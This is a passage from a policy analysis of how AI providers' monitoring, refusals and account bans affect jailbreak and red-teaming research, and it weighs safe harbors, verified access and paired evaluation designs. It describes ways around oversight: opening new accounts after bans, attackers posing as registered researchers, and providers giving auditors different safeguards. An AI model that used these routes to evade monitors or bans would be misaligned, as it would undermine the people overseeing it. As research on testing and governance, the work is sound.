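Researchers who stay on a monitored service can lower their risk by making less alarming requests. Longpre and colleagues suggest that researchers might study milder prompt attacks instead of more dangerous ones, or text instead of more provocative images. They also observe that many researchers wait to see what others get away with and design their own work to match. If the first few studies use mild requests, later ones may do the same, even if no provider has objected to stronger ones.

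Testing with milder requests could make a published result misleading. Suppose the student asks for an insulting poem instead of ransomware and gets past the refusal in 80 percent of her attempts. Her provider may have no classifier for insulting poems but a very good one for malware. Her result would apply only to insults, but a reader might conclude that the model's protection against cybercrime was poor. A mild request could also make the protection look better than it is, if it doesn't test the weakest part of a safeguard.

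There is little direct evidence that researchers soften their questions. Longpre and colleagues report this as a theme from their discussions but name no study in which it happened. The surveillance studies offer some indirect support, because the most sensitive topics lost the most readers. So does a comment in the 2017 survey from a person who reported avoiding products from companies that threaten researchers. That person changed targets rather than questions, but for a similar reason.

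Researchers also choose mild test requests for reasons unrelated to providers. A university ethics board may forbid a student to collect working instructions for a bomb, and generating some kinds of images is a crime even for research. To isolate the effect of monitoring, an experimenter could have researchers register their test requests, assign each researcher to a monitored service or a downloaded model, and compare how much the two groups then toned down their requests.

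### Moving to open-weight models

In 2024, researchers were already using downloaded models to avoid account bans. Longpre and colleagues wrote that most of the red teaming they knew of involved either OpenAI's models or Meta's Llama models, and that Llama was popular because researchers could test it on their own computers without having their accounts closed. This is the clearest link between enforcement and researchers' choice of model. But a downloaded model also lets researchers examine how it works internally and repeat an experiment on the same version, so many of them would have chosen Llama anyway.

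In July 2026 TechCrunch reported on security researchers who were turning away from American models. Begeek's *À force de verrouiller leurs IA* (2026) and Antipov's *Хочешь проверить эксплойт — сначала докажи ИИ, что не злодей* (2026) retell the story. Chris Thompson, who runs the security company RemoteThreat, said that the models answered inconsistently and that their limits changed almost daily, even for people in the companies' verified access programs. In his view, this was pushing serious researchers toward downloadable models such as GLM, from the Chinese company Zhipu.

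Thompson and an unnamed employee of a company that makes smartphone components were both complaining about refusals. The employee said that outside Anthropic's program, the tools became almost useless once they detected security work. Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security firm NCC Group, said refusals hinder defenders because a tester often has to try exploiting a bug to find out whether it is dangerous.

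Paolo Stagno, the chief technology officer of Crowdfense, was concerned instead about leaks. His team uses leading hosted models mainly for reverse engineering but prefers local ones for finding vulnerabilities and building exploits, so that unpublished flaws do not leak to the cloud or end up in a future model's training data. Antipov notes that an undisclosed flaw can be worth millions of dollars. Stagno's objection is to letting a provider hold the text, which monitoring often requires, so his team might prefer local models even if the provider promised never to ban anyone.

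Other reports from the same summer also discuss refusals. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (2026) describes how the New York startup Hugging Face used Zhipu's GLM-5.2 to analyze data from a rogue AI agent built with OpenAI's technology. The episode raised fears that American guardrails would send customers to Chinese companies. Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty* warns security teams that a hosted model may refuse legitimate work and advises them to track how often it does.

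Refusals and monitoring are likely to deter different people. Thompson and Anley want a model to help them examine other software, so every refusal slows them down. The student is examining the model itself, so refusals are among her results, and she has much more to fear from a monitoring system that counts them and then bans her. Thompson also wants more open access with penalties for abuse, which a provider could hardly impose without a way to detect the abuse. Researchers like him might accept more monitoring in exchange for fewer refusals.

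Anthropic's recent changes make it possible to separate the effect of refusals from the effect of storing prompts. In August 2026 it sharply reduced the number of biology requests that Fable 5 diverted to a weaker model, but it kept storing prompts for 30 days. If biologists who had left came back that autumn, refusals had probably driven them away. Customers who join Enterprise Frontier Safeguards get a different storage arrangement but still face classifiers. If security teams returned after joining, storage had probably mattered more. Anthropic could publish both comparisons without naming any customers.

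There is good evidence that some security researchers prefer open-weight models, and fairly good evidence that refusals are one reason. The evidence that monitoring causes them to switch is weaker, and consists mainly of Stagno's worry about confidentiality and the 2024 account of Llama.

### Research that continues

People who doubt that monitoring does much damage to safety research can point to the attacks that researchers keep publishing. *Researchers used Claude to hack OpenAI* (Bradbury, 2026) describes researchers who used Claude to break into OpenAI in under 72 hours and made the result public. Anthropic's monitoring, whatever it recorded, did not prevent this prominent offensive security research, which used a hosted American model. Jailbreak research has also continued, including the UK AI Security Institute's work on automated attacks in February 2026.

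Fear does not stop everyone, either. In the 2017 survey, 31 percent of those who had feared legal action disagreed that legal concerns had ever made them avoid a target. Some of the people Park and Thomas interviewed also carried on despite the risks, often because they saw their work as a public service.

Some researchers have little reason to worry, because the provider has given them permission or exempted their accounts. Providers may therefore receive plenty of useful criticism even if they deter most outsiders. But a government institute can negotiate an exception much more easily than a student or an artist like Southen, so the remaining research may come from a narrower group with closer ties to the companies.

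A long list of publications also omits any studies that researchers were too afraid to do. If researchers published 100 jailbreak studies in a year and fear had prevented another 30, the field would still look healthy. The number of studies could even rise while monitoring deterred more people, because AI had become a more popular subject. The continuing research is strong evidence that monitoring has not shut the field down, but it is little help in judging whether monitoring has made the field smaller or its researchers more timid.

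### What tests on a downloaded model leave out

Moving to an open-weight model does not always make research less useful. The student can study why a jailbreak works, compare defenses and share an experiment that others can repeat. Some of her findings may apply to hosted models too. CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards*, a September 2026 podcast episode, discusses jailbreaks that researchers found on small open-weight models and that then worked directly on leading systems.

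Other attacks do not carry over from one model to another. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time in simulated tests. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards in place. Anthropic published this comparison of its own product with a competitor's, so independent replication would be valuable. A researcher attempting it would have to attack Claude on Anthropic's service, which the company's usage policy forbids without permission.

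A downloaded model also comes without the provider's classifiers and account restrictions. Researchers who test one cannot learn whether the classifiers catch a new jailbreak, how many attempts an attacker gets before a ban, or whether a ban keeps him out. They cannot check whether a company has fixed a reported flaw, which is the test Boucher abandoned.

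## Safe harbors and verified access for researchers

A researcher can test a hosted service only while she has an account on it. Providers could protect researchers' accounts and still monitor them by offering safe harbors for good-faith testing. A legal safe harbor is a promise not to sue the researcher, and a technical safe harbor is a promise not to suspend her account. Some providers instead offer verified access, relaxing some restrictions for users whose identity and purpose they have checked.

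### What each side would promise

Longpre and colleagues drafted both promises. Under the legal safe harbor, a company would not take or threaten legal action against a good-faith researcher who followed its rules for reporting flaws. It would treat her testing as authorized under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking. It would also give up claims under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, the law that made Boucher afraid to open a second account. It would waive any terms of service that forbade the research. If someone else sued her over the work, the company would make it known that she had acted in good faith.

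A company's safe harbor promise would cover only civil lawsuits, because a company cannot bind a prosecutor. Even that could reassure researchers who are worried about being sued. When The New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI argued that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking.

The technical safe harbor is looser. The company would make "all reasonable efforts" not to penalize accounts engaged in good-faith research, and could not restrict a project because the results might embarrass the company. It would offer independent and timely review of research proposals, hear appeals against suspensions, and restore any account it had penalized by mistake.

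In return, the researcher would test only the systems the company had opened to testing. She would report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. She would not disrupt the service, and if she found other people's data, she would stop, report it and delete her copies. The doctoral student could accept these terms without changing her experiment, although she might have to publish three months later.

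### Who decides that a tester acted in good faith

Both promises do little to protect researchers if the company alone decides who qualifies. In 2024 Meta and Anthropic each reserved "final and sole discretion" over whether a security researcher was acting in good faith. Longpre and colleagues consider giving up this discretion the most important condition of a legal safe harbor. A researcher would have to be able to justify her conduct in court if necessary.

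HackerOne asks the company and the researcher to reach an agreement, and to consult common security research practices if they can't. It does not appoint a third party to settle disputes, so if they disagreed about a ban, the company would keep control of the account while they talked.

Longpre and colleagues argue that safe harbors would not protect attackers, because the protection depends on what a person turns out to have done. This is convincing for lawsuits, since a company that holds off suing a supposed researcher can still sue him after he attacks a hospital. It is less convincing for suspensions, because the provider has to decide about an account while the suspicious prompts are arriving, before anyone knows what the user will do with the answers. Longpre and colleagues accept that a provider may need to review an exemption in advance, or at least when it suspends someone unfairly.

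### A case that goes through registration

Suppose the student registers her project before sending any prompts. Under the scheme Longpre and colleagues sketch, she gives her name and university, the names of the other investigators and the API key she will use. She also lists the project's dates and the forbidden subjects she plans to test, in her case ransomware.

A week later the provider's monitor flags her account for 40 rewordings of one request. Before deciding whether to ban her, the provider looks up the key, finds her form, and checks whether she belongs to a recognized research institution, whether the flagged prompts match her stated topic and dates, and whether she has broken the rules on disclosure. She passes, so her account stays open. If the provider still had doubts, it could suspend the account and contact her supervisor. She could then appeal, ideally to an impartial reviewer,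 and would get an answer within a fixed time such as 30 days.

The provider continues to monitor her throughout, and the form adds information that her prompts could not supply. The provider can also compare her later behavior with the form. If someone stole her key and began asking about a particular hospital's network, the mismatch would stand out.

A researcher who registered to test a jailbreak on ransomware requests may come to suspect that it is universal. She can confirm this only by trying it on other forbidden subjects, such as explosives, which her registration doesn't cover. Continuing without permission would put her outside the provider's criteria, but waiting for it could delay her by weeks. A registration scheme for jailbreak research therefore needs a quick way to amend a plan, or broad permission to try a small number of requests on other subjects.

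Registration also lets the provider identify the tester's account. A company that wanted a flattering result could apply stricter filters to that account, and the tester would then measure safeguards that ordinary users never encounter. She could check by having a colleague repeat a few prompts from an unregistered account, but the safe harbor would not protect that colleague.

A university or nonprofit, rather than the AI company, could approve researchers. Longpre and colleagues suggest that trusted institutions admit their own researchers, issue them traceable API keys, and take responsibility for any misuse of those keys. They propose starting with the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a US program that already connects AI companies with researchers, and cite as a precedent the University of Michigan's role as intermediary for research on Meta's user data. The AI company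 would then have less opportunity to choose friendly examiners, though it could still decide which institutions to trust. An institution responsible for misuse might also refuse a student whose project looked risky.

### A case that goes through later review

Suppose a freelance translator in Addis Ababa notices that a model refuses to write ransomware when asked in English but agrees when asked in Amharic. She did not set out to do research and has not registered anything. Over two evenings she tries 60 forbidden requests in both languages and records the results in a spreadsheet, and on the second evening the provider bans her.

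A reviewer with access to her transcripts could find good evidence for her account. The prompts come in matching pairs, and she never asked the model to repair the ransomware or adapt it to a victim's computers. Her case would be stronger if she had emailed the provider about the problem after the first evening.

But she has no supervisor to vouch for her. Under the scheme that combines registration with appeals, the provider may suspend a flagged account that isn't registered, and it asks whether the tester belongs to a recognized institution. She would fail both tests, as might an independent artist like Southen. Longpre and colleagues also describe a simpler alternative, in which any researcher whose public interest work leads to a suspension can appeal. That would help her, though the flaw would stay open for the 30 days before a decision if nobody acted on her spreadsheet.

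A criminal could file the same appeal as an honest tester. He might report one minor jailbreak to look helpful and keep a better one for himself. A reviewer could catch him if the second jailbreak appeared in the transcripts, but not if the provider had stored no transcripts or he had developed it on another account. An honest tester's best evidence may therefore be the record that monitoring creates.

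A provider could improve the translator's chances by letting anyone file a short, dated plan before testing, with no need for an institutional affiliation or prior approval. The plan would not guarantee protection, but it would be harder to dismiss than an explanation she wrote after the ban. The criminal could file one too, but that would give the provider a description of the activity it was trying to detect.

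### When attackers pose as researchers

The main objection to a technical safe harbor is that attackers will claim to be researchers. Some certainly will, so the risk depends on how many succeed and what they gain.

In the earlier example, a highly accurate monitor flagged 90 percent of 100 attackers, 90 percent of 1,000 researchers, and 10 other accounts, so attackers made up 9 percent of the flags. Suppose 800 of the researchers now register, and some attackers also manage to register. These figures are again invented.

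| | 10 attackers register | 50 attackers register |
|---|---|---|
| Registered accounts flagged | 729 | 765 |
| Attackers' share of these | 1% | 6% |
| Unregistered accounts flagged | 271 | 235 |
| Attackers' share of these | 30% | 19% |

Even if half of all attackers passed verification, a flag on a registered account would still be weaker evidence of an attack than a flag was before registration began. Registration also makes attackers easier to find among the unregistered accounts, because most researchers are no longer in that group.

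That creates a problem for researchers who cannot register. Under the earlier assumption that missing an attacker is four times as harmful as banning an innocent user, the provider should ban an account when the chance of guilt is above 20 percent. With only 10 impostors, flagged unregistered accounts pass that threshold. The provider would ban 81 attackers, but also 180 unregistered researchers whom it would have left alone before. A safe harbor that covers only people at universities could therefore leave the translator worse off than having no safe harbor.

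An impostor could also save a lot of money. In the earlier cost formula, an attacker who needed 600 flagged attempts, lost each account after five flags and paid $200 for each new one would spend $24,000. If he could register under a scientist's name for $5,000 and the provider never banned registered accounts, he would pay only once. But if the provider examined each registered account after 100 flags and exposed him every time, he would need six false identities, at a total cost of $30,000.

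A technical safe harbor should protect registered researchers from automatic bans but not from scrutiny. The scheme of Longpre and colleagues does this, because a flag still leads to a check. The provider can also keep its classifiers on for registered accounts. An impostor would still benefit from having more time to search for a jailbreak, but registration alone would not get his dangerous requests answered.

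For the most dangerous subjects, the provider could reasonably refuse to rely on a form and a supervisor's email, because one successful impostor might learn how to build a biological weapon. It could instead ask researchers to use harmless stand-in questions, or to work under supervision on a system where the provider can contain the results.

### What companies promise now

AI companies have moved slowly toward legal safe harbors. In July 2023, several pledged at the White House to encourage outsiders to find and report flaws. After seeing an early draft by Longpre and colleagues, OpenAI extended its legal safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". Cohere allowed adversarial testing if researchers reported the results. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking other companies to do the same.

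Eleven months later, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) still described no major developer as offering comprehensive protection. The brief was written by people who had worked on the original proposal and relied on the same review of seven companies, so it is not independent confirmation. OpenAI's current ban on unsolicited safety testing is in tension with its earlier promise to academic researchers.

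HackerOne (2026) offers companies a standard text, the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor. A company that adopts it promises to treat good-faith AI research as authorized, refrain from legal action, and grant researchers a limited exemption from restrictive terms of service. The company also promises to support researchers if a third party pursues a claim over the authorized work. These promises cover only AI systems that the company owns or controls. A firm with a customer service chatbot built on Claude could therefore authorize tests of the chatbot, but could not waive Anthropic's rules for the underlying model.

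HackerOne's older safe harbor, which covers ordinary software, is on by default in new programs, but companies must opt in to the AI version. A company that opts in can turn it off only through HackerOne, and may not retroactively withdraw protection from research that qualified. Adopting the safe harbor does not expand which systems researchers may test.

The launch announcement does not name any AI developer that has adopted the new text. OpenAI and Anthropic did not respond when CyberScoop asked for comment for its article *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. HackerOne's description of the safe harbor does not mention account suspensions. The exemption from terms of service might remove the usual reason for a ban, but an automated system could still ban a researcher, who would have no stated right to get her account back.

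Longpre and colleagues reported in 2024 that Meta's safe harbor covered privacy and security problems, such as extracting training data from Llama 2, but not jailbreaks in general. Google's exception protects only people who join its own testing programs.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI goes further on paper. This voluntary code, published in July 2025, helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter asks them to give independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, and not to retaliate by legal or technical means for testing or publishing. Closing an account in response to a critical paper would plausibly count as technical retaliation. The evaluators must not disrupt the service, misuse personal data, endanger the public or use their findings as a threat. Companies may normally delay publication by no more than 30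 business days.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral AI signed the whole code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. The protection covers evaluators whom a company has given access under its own published criteria. The student might qualify if she applied, but she could not claim the protection simply by starting to test.

### Bug bounties and Anthropic's jailbreak program

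A bug bounty can give a researcher permission without a long application. Alongside Fable 5, Anthropic opened a HackerOne program where security researchers can submit possible cybersecurity jailbreaks. In the announcement, Anthropic invites reports but makes no promise about the accounts people use to find the jailbreaks. A researcher would have to rely on the program's rules, or argue that the invitation was the "prior authorization" that Anthropic's usage policy requires.

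Anthropic also published a draft scale for the severity of such jailbreaks, from 0 for informational findings to 4 for critical ones. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The score depends on how much more an attacker can do with the jailbreak than with existing tools, how many different tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to turn it into a working attack, and how easily an attacker could discover it. Anthropic may raise the calculated score but not lower it.

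If a jailbreak gives attackers nothing beyond their existing tools, scoring stops and the result is 0. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover the flaw then would have been severe, but the same jailbreak would score 0 today because every scanner detects it.

This scale is a sensible way to decide which jailbreaks to fix first, but it doesn't measure what the student wants to know. If her jailbreak produced only ransomware that a downloaded model could write equally well, it might score 0, even though it had defeated a safeguard Anthropic intended to hold. The scale also treats a jailbreak as harder to discover if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, so publishing it raises its severity. That reflects the real risk, but it gives a company one more reason to prefer that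 researchers not publish.

Anthropic's responsible disclosure policy, as CyberScoop describes it, supports researchers' right to publish but asks them to coordinate the timing. It also expects them to do no more than is necessary to prove that a vulnerability exists. That limit suits someone who has found a single flaw in a website, but measuring how often a safeguard fails takes hundreds of attempts, most of them unnecessary to prove that it can fail.

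### Verified access for cybersecurity and biology

Verified access is mainly for people who want to use a model for sensitive work, rather than test its safeguards. For example, a company's security team might want to use Fable 5 to break into a copy of the company's network, but the classifiers would normally block this.

When Anthropic described its classifiers, it said it expected to block such work in Fable 5 until it could better restrict access to "known good actors". Anthropic's verification programs and OpenAI's exceptions for specific partners are both ways to identify these actors.

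Anthropic prohibits ransomware outright because it is far more useful to attackers than to defenders, so the student's test request might still be blocked and flagged even if she passed a check for security professionals. She is studying the block, so she doesn't need Anthropic to lift it, but she does need a promise that she won't be banned for trying to get past it. Verified access does not necessarily include that promise.

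A toxicologist has more to gain from verified access, because Fable 5's public safeguards still block much professional work in her field. But having a real scientific job does not prove that someone's purpose is harmless. The platform for virologists that Anthropic banned had users at military institutions, who could presumably have shown real credentials. For biology, a provider would have to check the project and the laboratory's safety controls as well as the applicant's identity.

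A provider can relax its classifiers for verified users and still monitor them. Anthropic lists access controls, safety training and offline monitoring as safeguards in addition to its classifiers. It has good reason to keep monitoring verified accounts in particular, because anyone who steals one also gets its privileges.

Verification does not seem to make access dependable, either. Thompson complained about shifting limits, and a member of an OpenAI cybersecurity program reported losing an account. OpenAI also runs a network of outside red teamers, selected through applications. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI commissions the work and chooses who does it, and that some members may work as little as five to ten hours a year. Such a network can find serious flaws before a launch, but its members do not choose what to test.

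The arrangements have different strengths.

| | Who decides | Delay | People outside rich institutions | Opening for impostors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registration with a safe harbor | Ideally a university or nonprofit | Before testing, if someone has to approve the plan | Poor, unless individuals can register | A false or borrowed affiliation |
| Review after a suspension | Ideally an impartial reviewer | None at first, then perhaps 30 days without an account | Good, if anyone can appeal | A false explanation after the ban |
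| Verified access | The provider | Depends on the provider's queue | Often poor | A stolen identity or a misleading project |
| Bug bounty | The provider, within published rules | Little, if the program is open to everyone | Good, for flaws the program accepts | Minor reports used as cover |

Verified access gives users the least independence, because the provider chooses who gets it and can withdraw it. Longpre and colleagues report that applicants without connections to a company may never hear back. But a safe harbor would not help a security team that needs Fable 5 to attack its own network, because the model can still refuse the team's requests even if the account stays open.

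### What US law protects

The Justice Department's 2022 policy covers only federal charges under the CFAA, so it does not stop a company from suing or a state from prosecuting. A later administration could withdraw it without a vote in Congress. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, told CyberScoop that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". The student's work on ransomware looks much like security research, but someone testing whether a model discriminates against job applicants might find it harder to rely on the policy.

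Researchers also sought protection from liability under copyright law. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids circumventing technology that controls access to copyrighted works. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions on the advice of the Register of Copyrights. In 2023, Jonathan Weiss petitioned for an exemption to study bias in generative AI, and supporters asked the Copyright Office to extend it to research on other harmful outputs. The Justice Department's computer crime section and Senator Mark Warner sent letters stressing the value of such research.

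In the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), the Register agreed that the research was important and probably did not infringe copyright, but she recommended against the exemption. She concluded that the researchers' difficulties came from other companies' control of the platforms and their ability to close accounts under their terms of service, not from section 1201. The exemption's supporters had cited the paper by Longpre and colleagues, and the Register quoted its statement that legal safe harbors do not prevent account suspensions.

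The Register considered each of the researchers' methods. A banned researcher who opens a new account enters a valid password, and most district courts have held that using valid credentials without permission is not circumvention. Someone who slows their requests to stay under a usage limit is complying with the limit. A jailbreak prompt may defeat the purpose of a safeguard, but the system processes it like any other prompt. The Register also doubted that safeguards control access to a copyrighted work, since an almost endless variety of prompts can pass through them.

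The Register of Copyrights accepted that account bans can limit research. One team had left Baidu's chatbot Ernie out of its main jailbreak study, partly because repeated attempts got accounts suspended. But she saw no evidence that the team would have continued if copyright law had been different. The Librarian of Congress adopted her recommendations in full, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024).

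The refusal was partly a victory for researchers. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy welcomed the reasoning because researchers can now cite it in their defense if a company threatens them under section 1201 for jailbreaking or opening a new account. Boucher's fear of a copyright claim over a second account therefore has less basis than it seemed to. But the Register said she was not approving the conduct, and a court could read the law differently. The Center also warns that other techniques, such as breaking encryption for research unrelated to security, may still be illegal, and that the CFAA remains a risk.

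In the next round, now under way, supporters of new exemptions must submit their first comments by December 7, 2026, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*. Opponents have until February 22, 2027, and replies are due on March 22. The Office has sorted the petitions into ten classes. Its overview names only one, on repairing devices that run on software, and does not indicate whether another covers AI research. The Register intends to renew the existing exemption for good-faith security research, along with nearly all the others, until October 2030.

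If AI researchers apply for an exemption again, they will need to show that section 1201 itself prevents their work, for example by stopping them from breaking the encryption on a device that contains a model. Even if they win one, providers could still ban them. Congress could require large providers to offer a technical safe harbor, and the Register noted in 2024 that Congress might wish to act on AI research. Unlike a copyright exemption, a statute could require an outside reviewer and a deadline for appeals.

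## What monitoring does to third-party evaluation

Even if a law kept the student's account open, her results could be misleading. In third-party evaluation, people outside the developer test a model so that the public does not have to take the developer's word for its safety. The public wants to know whether the defenses, which include bans as well as filters, would stop a criminal. Monitoring can keep a tester from measuring bans and filters at once, and it can reveal her findings to the provider before she publishes them.

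### Invited, registered and unannounced evaluators

Invited evaluators work under contract with the provider. OpenAI has given outside organizations early versions of its models since GPT-4 and lets them apply their own methods. The evaluators of GPT-5 examined its skill at cyberattacks and its capacity for deception, among other things. Monitoring poses little risk to invited evaluators, because the provider expects their prompts and can quickly undo a mistaken ban. But an unreleased model has no ordinary customers, so the evaluators cannot observe how well the provider finds one attacker among millions of accounts.

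Registered evaluators choose their own questions and test the public service, but the provider knows which accounts are theirs. The student would be a registered evaluator if she filed her research plan under a safe harbor. She would no longer have to worry about a ban, but the provider could link every prompt to her name.

Unannounced evaluators use ordinary accounts and tell the provider nothing until they have finished. The provider has no reason to treat them differently from anyone else, so they face the same defenses as a criminal, including bans. They also break most providers' rules and may lose their accounts mid-test, as the translator in Addis Ababa did on her second evening.

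### How bans distort a test

Suppose 20 testers each look for a universal jailbreak. The provider normally bans an account after 20 flags, but it has promised not to ban the testers' accounts. Eight of them succeed, after collecting 6, 14, 35, 60, 90, 150, 240 and 400 flags, so they report a success rate of 40 percent. On ordinary accounts, the provider would have banned six of those eight before they succeeded, and the rate would have been 10 percent.

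The lower figure can mislead too. If the testers had used only ordinary accounts, nobody could have known that six of the banned testers would have succeeded with more time. Statisticians call such data censored, because observation stops before the outcome is clear. They can correct for this if the people who drop out are otherwise similar to those who stay. Banned testers probably differ from the rest, because the provider bans those who collect the most flags, and they may be the clumsiest or the most persistent.

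Neither figure accounts for criminals who open a new account after every ban. At 20 flags per account, the tester who needed 400 flags would go through about 20 accounts, which would cost $200 at $10 each. If most criminals would pay that, the 40 percent from the exempt accounts is the better estimate. At $200 each, the accounts would cost $4,000, and more criminals might give up.

### A pair of tests

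A provider could measure both filters and bans by running two tests on the same version of the model, with the same forbidden requests, and randomly assigning testers to the two tests.

| | Exempt accounts | Ordinary accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers | On | On |
| Bans | The provider logs when it would have banned the account, but does not ban it | The provider bans the account as usual |
| Who knows the testers' names | The provider | An outside organization |
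| What the test measures | Hours and flags needed to find a jailbreak | Harmful answers obtained before each ban, accounts lost, and time needed to return |

The exempt accounts would show how strong the filters are, and comparing the two groups would show how much the bans add. Testers on ordinary accounts would sign up and pay as customers do, and could return after a ban by any lawful means. The provider would have to authorize this beforehand, since its rules forbid it, but the employees who review flags should not know about the test. A few of their colleagues would have to know, so they could step in if a reviewer was about to report a tester to the police.

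Banks already accept similar tests. Under TIBER-EU, a framework the European Central Bank published in 2018, hired testers attack a bank's live systems while only a small control team at the bank knows about the test.

The logs from the exempt accounts would also let the outside organization check the provider's assumptions. Suppose the provider logged a ban after about 20 flags on each exempt account, but testers on ordinary accounts weren't banned until they had 200. Either the provider's reviewers would be much slower than it believed, or it would be treating the two groups differently.

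The tests would need many participants. Suppose 40 percent of testers succeeded on exempt accounts and 25 percent on ordinary ones. With 20 people in each group, that gap could easily arise by chance. With 200, it would be about three times its standard error, so chance would be an unlikely explanation. Automated attacks could supply many of the attempts more cheaply, though they would reveal less about how people behave after a ban. For the most dangerous subjects, such as biological weapons, both groups should use harmless stand-in questions.

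### When the provider knows who is testing

Suppose the student finds, on her registered account, that the malware filter misses 80 percent of her requests. The provider may have stored her flagged prompts, and its reviewers could learn of her finding weeks before her paper appears. They might repair the filter, which would protect the public, but the company might also announce the repair before she published, or tell journalists that her results were out of date. She could deposit a dated copy of her results with her university to prove when she found the flaw. The provider should repair a dangerous flaw even if doing so disrupts her experiment, but it could disclose when it made the repair and whether it learned of the flaw from a tester's account.

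A provider could also give known testers stronger safeguards than other users get. Volkswagen did something similar with its diesel cars, using software that detected emissions tests from signs such as the steering wheel's position, the speed and how long the engine had been running. During a test, the car kept its nitrogen oxide emissions within the legal limit, but on the road it emitted up to 40 times as much. Researchers at West Virginia University measured the excess in 2013 by driving cars on ordinary roads with test equipment on board, and published their results the following year. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015, after American regulators followed up on the results.

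An AI provider could look up a registered tester's key and apply a stricter filter to it, whereas Volkswagen's software had to infer when a test was under way. Providers can also change answers without the user noticing, as Anthropic planned to do with Fable 5's help on AI development, but Anthropic disclosed that plan in advance and did not aim it at people testing safeguards.

No one appears to have published evidence that an AI provider has given safety testers' accounts different safeguards to improve a result. The nearest known case involves a popularity ranking. In April 2025 Meta advertised its Llama 4 Maverick model's high rank on LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers. Meta had submitted an experimental version tuned for conversation, not the version the public could download. Its announcement mentioned this, but LMArena said Meta had misread its policy. LMArena then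 changed its rules.

*Under Manipulations, Are Some AI Models Harder to Audit?* (Godinot et al., 2024) studies a platform that manipulates an audit by giving the auditor acceptable answers and behaving differently toward everyone else. The paper proves that if the platform's model is flexible enough to fit any data, no method of choosing questions works better than random sampling for estimating properties such as whether the model favors one group of people. The proof concerns fairness audits, but it gives safety testers a reason to make some of their requests hard to predict.

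*On the Relevance of APIs Facing Fairwashed Audits* (Bourrée et al., 2023) suggests a way to catch such a platform. The platform manipulates only the answers it gives through the official audit channel, so the auditor compares them with data collected from the public service. The comparison works only if the auditor has a good idea of how closely the two should agree.

A difference does not prove that anyone intended to deceive. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Gao, Liang and Guestrin compared the Llama models offered by 31 commercial services with the originals Meta released, and found detectable differences in the answers from 11 of the services. A company might have compressed a model to save money, without thinking about auditors.

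The student could make the same kind of comparison by sending 500 prompts from her registered account and the same 500 from ordinary ones. If the provider blocked 90 percent of the first set and 80 percent of the second, the difference would be very unlikely to be due to chance. With 50 prompts in each set, the same gap would be weak evidence, so a colleague who repeated only a few of her prompts would catch only crude manipulation. To avoid bans, she would have to spread the ordinary set over many accounts, which a monitor could mistake for coordinated abuse.

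### The withdrawal of Fable 5

In June 2026 a report from outside testers led to the withdrawal of a major AI model. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public on June 9. On the same day it gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to selected partners in Project Glasswing, its program for defensive cybersecurity. Before the launch, Anthropic, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private organizations had together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak.

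But invited testers had found weaknesses. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis from the Washington think tank CNAS, notes that Anthropic's documentation for the model described a jailbreak by the UK institute. The institute's testers developed it for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer tasks within days. Anthropic launched the model anyway, relying on its other defenses to limit the damage.

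Researchers at Amazon then tested the public model and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit the vulnerability. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, promptly told the company about the findings. On June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the flaw during a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did that day. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

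On June 12 the Commerce Department imposed export controls that barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone by about 10 p.m.

The two sides disagree about the hours before the order. An official told Axios that the administration had spent much of the morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said that the government called at 1 p.m., cited a national security threat without explaining it, and gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down. Both accounts come from unnamed people with a reason to blame the other side.

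### Three views of the flaw

Government officials thought that Anthropic had not taken the report seriously. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the flaw or pause access. In *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026), a senior official blamed the company's reaction for the controls. Officials called the controls "a last resort", according to a Politico story relayed by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. We Got This Covered, retelling the same story, reported that a White House official said the National Security Agency had verified Amazon's findings.

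The government may have had reasons besides the jailbreak. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said officials also suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Herrera and Nolan add that the National Security Agency had been pushing for emergency controls before Fable came out. The administration was also in a dispute with Anthropic over military uses of its models.

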